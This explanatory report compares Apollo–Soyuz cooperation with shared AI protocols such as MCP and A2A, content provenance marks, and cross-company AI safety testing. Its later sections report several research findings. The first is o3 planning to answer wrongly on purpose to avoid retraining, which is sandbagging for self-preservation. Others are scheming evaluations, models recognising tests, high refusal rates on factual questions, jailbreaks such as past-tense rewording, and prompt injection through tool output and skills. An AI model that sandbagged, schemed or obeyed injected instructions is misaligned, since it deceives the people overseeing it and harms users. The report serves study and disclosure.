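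Frutkin's rules suited rivals because if one side pulled out, the other would still have its own money, hardware and engineers. Neither was paying for the other's space programme, although critics complained that the United States was financing Soviet prestige. But this independence also made the agreement easy to leave. Once Apollo and Soyuz had landed, neither country needed anything from the other to continue its own programme.

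### The technology-transfer dispute

Some critics argued that a joint technical project would inevitably pass American space technology to the Soviet Union. Others thought the flight was a waste. In July 1975 Robert Hotz, the editor of *Aviation Week*, called the decision to fly it "foolish and feckless" and said the money should have gone to another Skylab or another project with a good return.

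The CIA expected neither side to gain much. In May 1973 one of its analysts briefed the staff of the House space committee, including Jack Swigert, who had flown on Apollo 13. Swigert asked what the United States could gain technologically, and the analyst answered "little or nothing", according to the agency's record, *Briefing to the House of Representatives Science and Astronautics Committee* (1973).

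Carl Duckett, who headed science and technology at the CIA, told senators on 4 June 1975 that he saw very few technical benefits for the United States and thought the value of the flight was political, according to the CIA's *DCI Briefing of the Subcommittee on Housing and Urban Development* (1975). He called the Soviet advantages "fairly minimal" because much of the information about Apollo was already public. He thought the main one would be seeing how efficiently the Americans trained. Proxmire was not persuaded and said the Soviets had more to gain.

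Duckett's opinion deserves some weight because he gave it in a secret session and his agency had no stake in defending the flight. He spoke six weeks before launch, but by then the engineers had exchanged most of what they would exchange.

Kraft and the Apollo commander, Stafford, reached a similar conclusion afterwards, although both had reason to defend the project. They told Ezell and Ezell that the Soviet engineers could have learned mainly about management, such as how NASA set schedules and fitted operational planning to equipment design. Kraft doubted that the Soviet organisation could have used these methods. NASA had also lent the Soviet side an Apollo radio, but was already replacing that model for the Shuttle. A Soviet engineer who opened the radio would still have lacked the factories to make its parts.

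Ten years after the flight, the Office of Technology Assessment found experts still divided. Some believed the Soviet side had obtained valuable information on command and control and on managing very complex systems. Others thought it had learned little that could harm American interests. The Office also quoted a 1980 Congressional Research Service report that had found "no evidence to date of any harmful effects" from technology passing to either side.

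The claim that the flight gave away important hardware has little support. The claim that it gave away management know-how is more plausible but much harder to test, because an analyst cannot identify a management method in a later spacecraft as they could a copied part. Duckett, Kraft and the more worried experts all pointed to this kind of know-how. People who meet with a team for years learn how it works, even if a clean interface can hide the hardware behind the docking ring.

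The United States also gained information from the Soviet Union. The Soviet programme published so little that joint work was one of the few ways to learn about it, whereas Soviet engineers could read about NASA in the open press. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a 1982 State Department study that listed space among four areas of cooperation in which the United States had gained more than the Soviet Union.

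### Plans for a second flight and the lapse of 1982

From October 1973 the Americans kept asking what the two countries might do after the docking, and each time the Soviet side asked them to wait until after the flight. Bushuyev told Lunney he did not have enough people to prepare one mission and discuss another. By the autumn of 1975, Ezell and Ezell record, NASA was moving its Apollo staff to the Shuttle and workmen were rearranging the offices in Houston.

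That winter the Soviet Union and Cuba intervened in the civil war in Angola, and the American government turned against détente. The two governments nevertheless renewed the space agreement for five years in May 1977, and NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to study a flight in which a Shuttle would visit a Salyut station. The two craft would have complemented each other, because a Salyut could stay in orbit for long periods and a Shuttle could carry people and heavy supplies up to it. One working group was to plan the experiments and another the operations, while a third considered an international space platform.

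The planners assumed a first flight in 1981 but made no further commitments. By 1978 the two governments were quarrelling over human rights, and the White House was unsure whether it wanted to be seen as the Soviet Union's partner in another expensive spectacle. The White House gradually set the project aside, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The project was already in trouble when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and the United States then cut back other joint work in space. After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union that included letting the space agreement expire in 1982.

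By the end of 1973, engineers were already testing full-scale docking hardware for Apollo–Soyuz, and both governments had publicly promised the flight. Shuttle–Salyut also had a target date, but it had only study groups, so the governments could abandon it with very little loss. A target date alone therefore does not explain why Apollo–Soyuz survived its political crises.

Space cooperation was convenient to cancel because a president could protest at once, while the losses to science came later and were hard to measure. The Office of Technology Assessment found that few people expected a cancellation to change Soviet behaviour on anything important. It also found little evidence that space cooperation had improved relations, and remarked that cooperation is easier to stop than to restart. James Morrison of NASA told a Senate committee in 1984 that once a project was under way, there were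 good reasons to finish it unless relations broke down badly.

Some less visible work continued. A Soviet satellite carried American medical devices in 1983. The two countries, with Canada and France, still ran a satellite system for locating people in distress. American instruments flew on two Soviet probes to Halley's Comet under arrangements with other countries, including West Germany and Hungary. France made no dramatic break in its own space work with the Soviet Union, because French planners valued the scientific returns and the open channel of communication more than a protest.

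### What became of the docking mechanism

In the 1980s Soviet engineers redesigned the docking mechanism for their own space shuttle, Buran, and the Mir space station. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the American and Russian governments wanted to fly together again. NASA's Shuttle needed a way to dock with Mir, so the American side bought the new mechanism from Energia, Bushuyev's old organisation. Critics in 1975 had worried about American technology going to Moscow, but in this case the technology went from Russia to the United States. The Shuttle *Atlantis* first used the mechanism at Mir in June 1995, and Shuttles docked there eight more times by 1998.

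| Version | Main use | Guides | Pairs of structural hooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo–Soyuz | The 1975 flight | Three, pointing outward | 8 |
| Later Russian version | Shuttle flights to Mir and the International Space Station | Three, pointing inward | 12 |
| International Docking System Standard | Newer American crew ships | Three, pointing inward | 12 |

The later versions kept the idea of matching rings with three guides, but they would not fit the hardware of 1975.

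The partnership of the 1990s broke Frutkin's rule against exchanging funds. NASA paid Russia about $400 million for work connected with Mir and then financed Zarya, the Russian-built first module of the International Space Station. The American government also wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to countries that were building missiles. The American and Russian parts of the station came to depend on each other, and the two countries kept operating it together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. This supports Roach's argument that dependence made the station partnership last.

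In 2010 the International Space Station's partners published the International Docking System Standard, which anyone may use. Like the drawings of 1972, it specifies what has to match and leaves the rest to the builder. SpaceX designed its own mechanism for Crew Dragon and Boeing used a NASA design for Starliner, but both ships can dock at the same ports. The Russian Soyuz still uses a probe, so a Crew Dragon could not dock with a Soyuz in trouble. Caldwell Johnson wanted a mechanism that would let any ship help any other, and that goal remains unmet, even between partners.

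### China and the Wolf Amendment

China carried out its first docking in November 2011, when the uncrewed Shenzhou 8 joined the small space laboratory Tiangong-1. Shenzhou 8's mechanism closely resembles the later Russian one, but a small difference in dimensions or loads could still prevent a Chinese ship from docking at a port built to the international standard. To find out, engineers would have to compare drawings and test the two mechanisms together, as Syromyatnikov's and White's teams did.

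NASA may not make a similar agreement with China on its own authority. The Wolf Amendment, which Congress passed in April 2011, bars NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies. A recent version, quoted in the law firm Ropes & Gray's *U.S. House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026), forbids NASA even to "develop, design, plan" a bilateral programme unless a later law specifically authorises it. Such a ban would have covered Gilruth's exploratory talks in Moscow in 1970.

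Following Frutkin's rules would not avoid the amendment's restrictions either. According to Ropes & Gray, organisations that receive NASA grants must promise not to work bilaterally with China even "under a no-exchange-of-funds basis". The amendment does permit multilateral work, and Chinese engineers can also read the published docking standard and build to it without NASA's help. Without joint tests, though, neither country could be confident that the hardware would work in an emergency.

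The ban is still in force as of early December 2026, but Congress has to keep renewing it as a condition in the acts that fund NASA. President Trump signed the 2026 act on 23 January, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). Congress had not passed a full budget for the next financial year when that year began in October, so a stopgap law is funding agencies at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to Smith (2026), in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*. Stopgap laws of this kind normally carry over the previous year's conditions.

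Congress shows little sign of dropping the ban. Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* reports that leaders of the space committees in both chambers have supported it. In May 2026 the House committee on competition with China called for stricter enforcement. Its announcement, *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026), alleges that hundreds of NASA-supported publications may have broken the rules because they had American and Chinese co-authors. Ropes & Gray objects that some of these cases may be innocent, since a researcher might have done the work in the United States and taken a post in China before the paper came out.

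In January 1971, Kissinger needed only one conversation to give Low permission to negotiate. A NASA administrator who wanted similar talks with China would need authorisation from Congress and a certification from the FBI, according to *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article that favours a stronger ban. Swope's proposal that American and Chinese ships be able to dock for crew safety faces the same obstacle, no matter how similar their docking rings already are.

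## Technical interfaces that competing AI developers already share

Private companies can use the same software interface without the permission from Congress that NASA would need to plan a docking with China. American and Chinese AI companies already share several such interfaces. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a set of message formats that lets an AI application work with outside tools and data. Anthropic published it in November 2024. OpenAI announced support in March 2025 and Google in April, although both compete with Anthropic for the same customers.

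### A connector for every pair

A model cannot look up a calendar or search a company's database on its own. Other software has to carry its request and bring back the answer. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) explained that before MCP, developers had to write a separate connection for every new source of data.

The work of connecting AI applications to tools grows quickly with the number of products. Connecting each of ten applications to each of a thousand tools takes 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 connectors. If they all use one message format, each application and tool needs to support it only once, which takes 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 implementations.

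David Soria Parra, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and the two built it in a few months, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). The protocol's specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) acknowledges inspiration from the Language Server Protocol, an older standard that lets any code editor support any programming language.

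### One exchange, step by step

MCP involves three pieces of software. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat program. It runs the model and keeps the conversation. For each outside service, the host creates a client, which exchanges messages with a server, a program that offers tools or data. The Model Context Protocol architecture guide adds a design rule that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. For example, a weather service receives the name of the city the user asked about, but not the rest of the conversation.

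The Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) uses the following exchange about the weather in New York as its example.

The client may, but need not, begin by asking the server what it can do. Every request must state which version of the protocol it follows and which optional features the client supports. Versions are named by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. If the server does not support the client's version, it returns an error with a fixed code. If it needs a feature that the client lacks, it returns a different error that names the feature. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), a server must also reject any request that leaves out the required information.

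The client next requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the inputs the tool accepts. The weather tool takes one input, a location, given as text. The server also specifies how long the client may reuse the list before requesting it again, which is five minutes in the example.

The host gives the list to the model, which may select a tool from it. If the model selects the weather tool, the client sends a numbered request with the tool's name and "New York". The server sends back the result, 72 °F and partly cloudy, with the same number. The host passes this result to the model, which writes the reply to the user.

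If a server lacks a detail it needs to complete a call, such as a username, it can mark its result as incomplete and request the detail. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached. If a call contains a bad value, such as a departure date in the past, the server returns a written explanation so that the model can correct the value and try again. Calling a tool that does not exist instead produces a protocol error, which a model can seldom fix.

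The rules do not cover which model the host runs, how its developer trained it, or how the model selects a weather tool. A weather server receives the same message from Claude, GPT or Gemini, and it can get its forecast from any source. The docking agreement similarly standardized the surfaces that had to meet and let each side build its own mechanism behind them.

### Changing the format while people are using it

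Until July 2026, an MCP client and server opened a connection with a handshake, exchanging versions and capabilities, and then kept a session going. Busy services run many copies of a server at once, so they had to send each later request to the copy that had handled the first one, or share the session's details among all the copies. The July version dropped the handshake and the session, so any copy can answer any request. Engineers at Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft endorsed the change in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post.

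Lunney's engineers had only a few mechanisms to alter when they changed the alignment pins, but MCP runs on thousands of servers with different owners. Its maintainers therefore let old and new versions run side by side, and promise at least twelve months between declaring a feature obsolete and removing it. One of the official programming toolkits lets a client try the new version and fall back to the old handshake if the server does not support it. If a programmer turns the fallback off, connections to older servers fail, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*.

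### From Anthropic's project to a shared body

By December 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported MCP, and developers had created more than 10,000 servers for it, SD Times reported. Anthropic's rivals depended on a format that Anthropic could in principle change to suit itself.

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after widely used open-source software. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose. The Stack lists eight top-level (Platinum) members: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each paid $350,000 ($2.8 million in total) for a say in the foundation's strategy, budget and choice of new projects.

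MCP's maintainers keep full authority over its technical direction, while the foundation's board handles spending, membership and new projects, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement of the transfer. Funding the foundation therefore does not bring control of the protocol. Anyone may propose a change through a public process that the project set up in July 2025. Soria Parra is still a lead maintainer, so Anthropic has kept a good deal of influence, but the maintainers also include people from its competitors. Clare Liguori, an engineer from AWS, joined the core group in April 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainer update.

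The maintainers have much the same authority that Johnson wanted for the docking designers. Unlike the Apollo–Soyuz teams, they do not need every participant's consent. A company that dislikes their decision can keep using an old version or publish a rival format.

Use of the protocol has grown quickly. Soria Parra and Delimarsky count more than 700 million downloads of the main programming toolkits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in November 2025. Total downloads since launch have passed 5 billion, and more than 2,500 people have contributed to the project. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated systems fetch the same toolkit repeatedly.

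Tool calls are a closer measure of actual use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP calls in August 2026 as in January. The foundation gives no absolute number, and part of the increase came from OpenAI widening access to MCP in ChatGPT over the same period. The increase still shows that one of Anthropic's closest competitors has built a large service on a format Anthropic invented.

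### Agents that hand work to other agents

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), announced in April 2025, connects agents to one another, whereas MCP was designed to connect an agent to tools. An agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, agrees with the first on a form of communication, such as text or audio, and hands over a task. A travel company's agent could pass a visa question to another company's agent without either company revealing how its agent works.

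A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that Google, AWS and Microsoft have built support for it into their cloud services. A2A has a much shorter record than MCP, and the number of backers does not measure how many tasks agents exchange.

Even a small mismatch between versions of A2A can break a connection. In older versions, an agent reported a task in progress as "working". Version 1.0, released in March 2026, uses "TASK_STATE_WORKING" instead, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* explains. A program written for the old word will not recognise the new one.

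The division of labour between the two protocols is becoming less clear. In November 2026 Anthropic added support for MCP servers that run long tasks, ask the user questions partway through, and supply "skills", written instructions for a particular job. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) describes Claude treating such a server more like another agent, learning from it and delegating to it. Two formats for the same job could split the market. This is less likely because both are under one foundation, although it leaves technical decisions to each project.

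The American government has taken a supporting role. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary technical standards, began an initiative on AI agents in February 2026. The initiative encourages industry-led standards and open protocols, and supports research on securing agents and establishing their identity. NIST has since joined the Agentic AI Foundation as an associate member. It can publish guidance and convene companies, but it cannot require them to adopt a protocol.

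### American and Chinese companies in the same bodies

Chinese companies have joined the foundation too. In February 2026 it announced Huawei and Lenovo as Gold members, the second tier (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Alibaba followed in August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, had joined by October, when the foundation had 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). When Huawei joined the same body as OpenAI and Google, Tech360.tv pointed out that it is under American sanctions.

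Membership does not prove that a company uses MCP, but Chinese companies were using it before they joined. In April 2025 Alibaba's cloud business began offering MCP services and Alipay released an MCP server for payments. American and Chinese developers therefore share this interface in practice. An American business can download an open-weight Chinese model, run it in its own application and connect to the same servers that ChatGPT uses, without changing the servers.

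The Chinese companies have less influence over the foundation than the American ones. Its technical committee, which reviews new projects, was set up with one representative from each of the eight Platinum members, all of them American. China also has its own projects, such as the Agent Network Protocol, which the developer Chang Gaowei started in 2024. It lets agents find each other across the internet and prove who they are without relying on one central company. It could serve as an alternative if political pressure split the shared bodies, though it has far fewer users than MCP.

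Competing developers also share PyTorch, a software library that Meta created and one of the main tools for building and training models worldwide. Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon joined the PyTorch Foundation at the highest membership level in September 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026). Chipmakers have reason to join because developers are unlikely to buy a chip that does not run their existing software.

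Unlike the summit agreement of 1972, these arrangements were not negotiated by the governments. Huawei's engineers could read the MCP specification and build to it even if the foundation expelled the company. In this respect MCP resembles the open docking standard of 2010 more than the drawings that Syromyatnikov and the Americans made together.

### Marks on AI-made content

Some shared interfaces have a safety purpose. One group marks pictures, sound, video or text as AI-generated, so that people and websites can tell them from photographs or a person's own writing. One company usually makes a picture and another displays it, so the mark is useful only if both follow the same format.

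The leading format for attached records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded it in 2021, and Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024. Under the C2PA standard, the program that makes a picture attaches a record of how it was made. The record includes a hash, a short number calculated from the file's contents, and a digital signature. When a viewer's software opens the file, it recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If someone has changed the picture without updating the record, the new hash won't match the recorded one.

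A valid record is hard to forge, but anyone can remove one. Many websites strip the record when a user uploads a picture, often just to make the file smaller, and a screenshot is a new file with no record. Software that checks records then can't distinguish the picture from the billions of ordinary pictures that never had one.

Watermarks are harder to lose because they are part of the content. Google DeepMind's SynthID slightly changes an image in ways that people do not notice but a detector can find. For text, a watermarking system uses a secret key to give every possible next word a score, and makes the model more likely to choose words with high scores. A detector that has the key compares a passage's average score with the average expected by chance.

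A simplified calculation shows why length and editing matter. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that unmarked text averages 0.50, and that watermarking raises the average to 0.55. The average for a passage of *n* words varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.29 ÷ √*n*:

- for 800 words: 0.29 ÷ √800 ≈ 0.010, so the mark stands about 4.9 standard deviations above chance
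- for 50 words: 0.29 ÷ √50 ≈ 0.041, so it stands only about 1.2 above chance

Ordinary text would almost never reach the first result by chance, but would reach the second about one time in nine. If someone rewrote half the words in the longer passage, the watermark's signal would drop to roughly 2.4 standard deviations. Translation can remove the watermark altogether. A detector also can find only the watermarks it was built for, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch the watermarking off.

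Since 1 September 2025, China has required AI services to put visible labels on certain kinds of content and a hidden label in the file's data. The hidden label follows a Chinese national standard rather than the C2PA format, so a program that reads only one of them will miss the other. American and Chinese companies therefore have no common interface for marking content, although they share the aim.

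### Why these agreements needed no treaty

NASA had little use for a universal docking mechanism while its ships docked only with each other. A seller of AI applications has more use for a common interface, because most of the tools its customers want to use belong to others. In the July 2026 release post, Tina Schuchman of Microsoft credited MCP with taking one of the company's products from dozens of connections to thousands. The post is promotional, but the claim is plausible because a shared protocol removes the need to build a separate connector for each pair of application and tool.

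Anthropic designed and published MCP itself, so it did not need to bring its rivals into negotiations. Any company that adopted MCP could also use the servers that developers had built for Claude. OpenAI could have published a competing format, but its users would have had to wait while developers rebuilt those servers. As more companies adopted MCP, staying out became a greater disadvantage. Moving the protocol to a foundation removed one of the remaining reasons for staying out, the fear of depending on a competitor.

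Companies also gave up little by joining. Supporting MCP does not slow a company's research or require it to reveal its weights. The company does lose the chance to lock customers in with a private format, which might have been valuable to a developer with a commanding lead, but none of the main developers had such a lead.

The participants hardly need to police the arrangement either. If a company's software sends a malformed request, the server rejects it within a fraction of a second, and the company's own customers complain. A programmer can check compatibility by trying to connect, whereas the Apollo–Soyuz engineers needed joint tests on two continents to learn whether their hardware fitted.

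Content marks lack this last advantage. When a website strips the record from a picture, the picture still displays without an error. The marks mostly benefit the public, while the developer and the website pay for them. That probably explains why companies that seem to fully support C2PA have still left many gaps in it, and why the Chinese government required marks by law.

### What a working connection does not guarantee

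Conforming to MCP is compatible with almost any behaviour by the model. An agent can follow the specification exactly while it deletes a customer's files, provided it sends the deletion request in the right format. Some of the protocol's rules do concern safety, but breaches of these rules are much harder for the other side to see:

| Rule in the specification | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|
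| Each request must state its version | The server rejects it |
| Each response must carry the number of its request | The client cannot match the answer to the question |
| Servers must check inputs and control access | Perhaps nothing, until someone abuses the server |
| Applications should let a person refuse a tool call | The server receives the same message either way |

The specification also leaves identity largely open. Clients and servers may state their names, but the protocol does not verify them, so the specification includes a warning not to base security decisions on them. This was deliberate. *MCP Dev Summit 2026* (Ashley, 2026) reports that maintainers from Anthropic, AWS, Microsoft and OpenAI made clear at a conference in April 2026 that MCP would not expand into identity or governance. The foundation has set up separate working groups on identity, security and regulation.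 Keeping the protocol narrow made it easier for rivals to accept, but it left the harder questions for later agreements.

Connecting systems creates risks that isolated systems do not have. A model processes the text a tool returns in much the same way as its user's instructions, so an agent that fetches a web page or document may follow instructions an attacker has hidden there, and may use its other connections to do so. Skills increase this risk because they are meant to be followed. They also update along with the server, which is convenient for honest developers but lets the server's owner, or someone who has broken into it, change the instructions without the user installing anything.

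Forkast reports two security surveys that measured more ordinary weaknesses. Trend Micro found 492 MCP servers that anyone on the network could reach, with no authentication or encryption, exposing 1,402 tools. BlueRock Security scanned more than 7,000 servers and judged 36.7 per cent, or about 2,600, potentially open to an attack in which an outsider tricks the server into fetching data from places the outsider cannot reach directly. The scan found the conditions for an attack but did not prove that one would succeed. Even so, the weakness is too common to blame on a few careless developers.

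Experts disagree about whether the July 2026 version helped. Forkast argues that removing sessions makes requests harder to track and adds to existing problems. Akamai, which sells security services, analysed the version shortly before its release and found that it eliminated several old risks, including session hijacking, but introduced new ones, such as phishing through the interactive panels that servers can now display. Both say developers now have to build protections that the protocol used to provide. SecurityWeek expects companies to need much of the following year to learn how to do this safely.

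The weaknesses reported in the two surveys do not depend on sessions, so the July changes neither caused nor fixed them. The specification recommends its authorisation rules for servers on the web but does not require them, so a server with no password can conform to the protocol, and every client that connects to it will work.

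## Safety tests and warnings exchanged between competing AI companies

Model behavior needs separate testing because a shared message format does not govern it. Developers test their own models before release, and in the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's.

### The 2025 exchange

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety evaluations on models the other had already released, and both published their results in August 2025. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

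OpenAI accessed the Claude models through the public API, the interface that customers use, so Anthropic did not have to share any model weights. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because these would have hidden much of the models' own behavior from the testers.

OpenAI reported on four kinds of behaviour:

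| Behaviour | How OpenAI tested it | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the operator's instructions | Hid a password in the instructions and tried to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini |
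| Avoiding false statements | Factual questions, with no web access | The Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| Scheming, such as lying about work or underperforming on purpose | 13 simulated tasks, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, with almost no difference between the two companies overall |

OpenAI scored the jailbreak tests with an automatic grader. When its staff read the answers it had marked as failures, they concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's. In one test, a landlord who despised babies and disabled people asked how to stay professional and within the law. The grader failed Opus 4's answer, which listed lawful ways to screen tenants and advised applying them equally to everyone.

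The factual questions raised a different problem, because the companies had made different choices about when a model should answer. On questions about music and entertainment, Opus 4 refused 62 per cent and got half of the rest right, while Sonnet 4 refused 81 per cent and got a quarter of the rest right. For every 100 questions, that gives:

- Opus 4: 38 answers, of which 19 were right and 19 wrong
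- Sonnet 4: 19 answers, of which about 5 were right and 14 wrong

Sonnet 4 made fewer errors but was much less useful. Whether it did better than Opus 4 depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and the two companies had not agreed on that.

Anthropic's tests covered misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, and o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including requests about biological weapons. A summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, adds that o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own Opus 4 in most respects, a finding that is more credible because it comes from a competitor.

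OpenAI said it learned that its research priorities were broadly right and that its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did well in outside tests. It found Anthropic's more unusual scenarios useful, including some about whistleblowing. It also concluded that shared testing tools and standards would make another round easier, and suggested that government institutes could help with these.

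Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon after the tests, in a dispute over its terms of use. Neither company appears to have announced a second round of mutual tests by early December 2026.

Anthropic has kept testing its rivals' models without a mutual testing agreement. In 2026 it ran simulations on 14 models from six developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. It looked for models that complied with harmful requests or acted against their users' instructions, for instance by protecting another model. Anyone who can buy access to a model can run tests like these. Under a mutual agreement, each company also relaxes safeguards for the other's testers and commits to having its own models examined.

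### Who set the pass mark

Before the joint docking tests of 1973 and 1974, American and Soviet engineers agreed on the test plan and on the range of speeds and misalignments the mechanisms had to withstand. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose its own tests and judged the results itself. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons, partly because it had developed many of its tests by looking for weaknesses in its own models. A Claude model might do well on those tests and still have weaknesses that OpenAI had not tested for.

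All six AI models were already on sale when the companies tested them, and a bad result did not oblige either company to withdraw one. In the Apollo–Soyuz tests, by contrast, if the docking rings had failed to latch in Houston, the engineers would have had to fix them or postpone the flight.

The exercise resembles the Apollo–Soyuz safety assessment reports more than the docking tests. The companies had better evidence than NASA did about most of Soyuz, because each examined the other's product directly instead of reading its rival's analysis. But NASA could refuse to launch if it was not satisfied with the Soviet answers, and OpenAI had no comparable power over a Claude release.

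### Why a passed test gives less assurance

The docking mechanisms that flew in July 1975 were the same units engineers had tested in Moscow the previous autumn, except for the altered pins and sockets. AI test results go out of date much faster. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, a few weeks before it published the results for GPT-5's predecessors. Anthropic's 2026 simulations included four successive versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.8. A developer can also change the instructions or filters around a model without renaming the model.

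Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so testers need not worry about differences between copies as they would with hardware, where one unit might be packed with grease and another not. But identical copies can behave very differently depending on what people type and which tools the model can use.

The docking engineers agreed on limits for contact speed and misalignment. If their mechanism worked at the extremes and at several points between them, they had good reason to expect it to work throughout that range. Nobody can set similar limits on what a user might type. OpenAI found that the Claude models were most vulnerable to harmful requests reworded as questions about the past. The Claude models explained which tactics for promoting racism had been most effective in history, a question that o3 and o4-mini resisted. But o4-mini gave detailed advice when asked in the past tense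 about faking a restaurant's hygiene records.

The place where an instruction appears can also change the result. In another test, OpenAI told the models to act as maths tutors and not give away answers, then tried to persuade them to give the answers. OpenAI's models accept instructions from the business that deploys them in a separate "developer message". Putting the tutoring instructions there raised o3's score above 98 per cent and GPT-4.1's above 75 per cent. The Claude models had no equivalent, so OpenAI did not use developer messages in the main comparison. This made the comparison fairer, but it did not show how OpenAI's models would perform for customers who used developer messages.

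Rare failures are easy to miss. OpenAI ran each scheming task 100 times and counted the tasks in which a model never schemed. Suppose a model schemes in 1 per cent of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that it shows nothing in 100 runs is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So the model would have a better than one-in-three chance of getting through the trials of that task without scheming. If customers then gave it a million similar tasks, it would scheme in about 10,000 of them. Testers can reduce this problem by running more trials, but only if the trials resemble what customers do.

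Some models also recognise when they are being tested. In one scenario, OpenAI led o3 to believe that a high score would cause its developers to train an ability out of it. In its written reasoning, o3 planned to answer some questions wrongly to keep its score from going above 50 per cent. OpenAI stresses that the situation was artificial and designed to put models under pressure. In a later post, OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

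Test results can be distorted when a model recognises that it is being tested. In an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, researchers trained o3 to avoid covert actions, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). But the models often reasoned that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

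A docking ring worked the same way whether or not Syromyatnikov was watching, but an AI model that can recognise a test may behave better during it. For such a model, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour. If the model helps a tester with a biological weapon, the developer has found a real fault, but a refusal shows only how the model responds to requests that look like the test.

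### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies also warn each other about faults and attacks, which requires less agreement than a common test does. Leading developers do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in July 2023. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026).

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members may share weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as details of people trying to break into a developer's systems; and "capabilities of concern", including an ability to help with biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

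The agreement also limits what members may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards and designing evaluations. A member that learns of a new jailbreak, for example, may use it to strengthen its own model. NASA and the Soviet engineers had a similar rule, exchanging little beyond what the joint flight required.

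The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements, but it has not published the number of warnings or described what changed. The claim is still plausible because a trick that works on one company's model often works on another's, as the past-tense questions did, so a company can gain from a warning without the sender losing much.

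According to the Forum's May 2026 brief, members might withhold warnings because they fear giving a competitor an advantage, being sued or being penalized by a regulator. The Forum therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from the incident reports that laws require. A company that had to file an official report every time it told its rivals about a near miss would probably tell them about fewer. The drawback is that the public learns little about what the companies tell each other.

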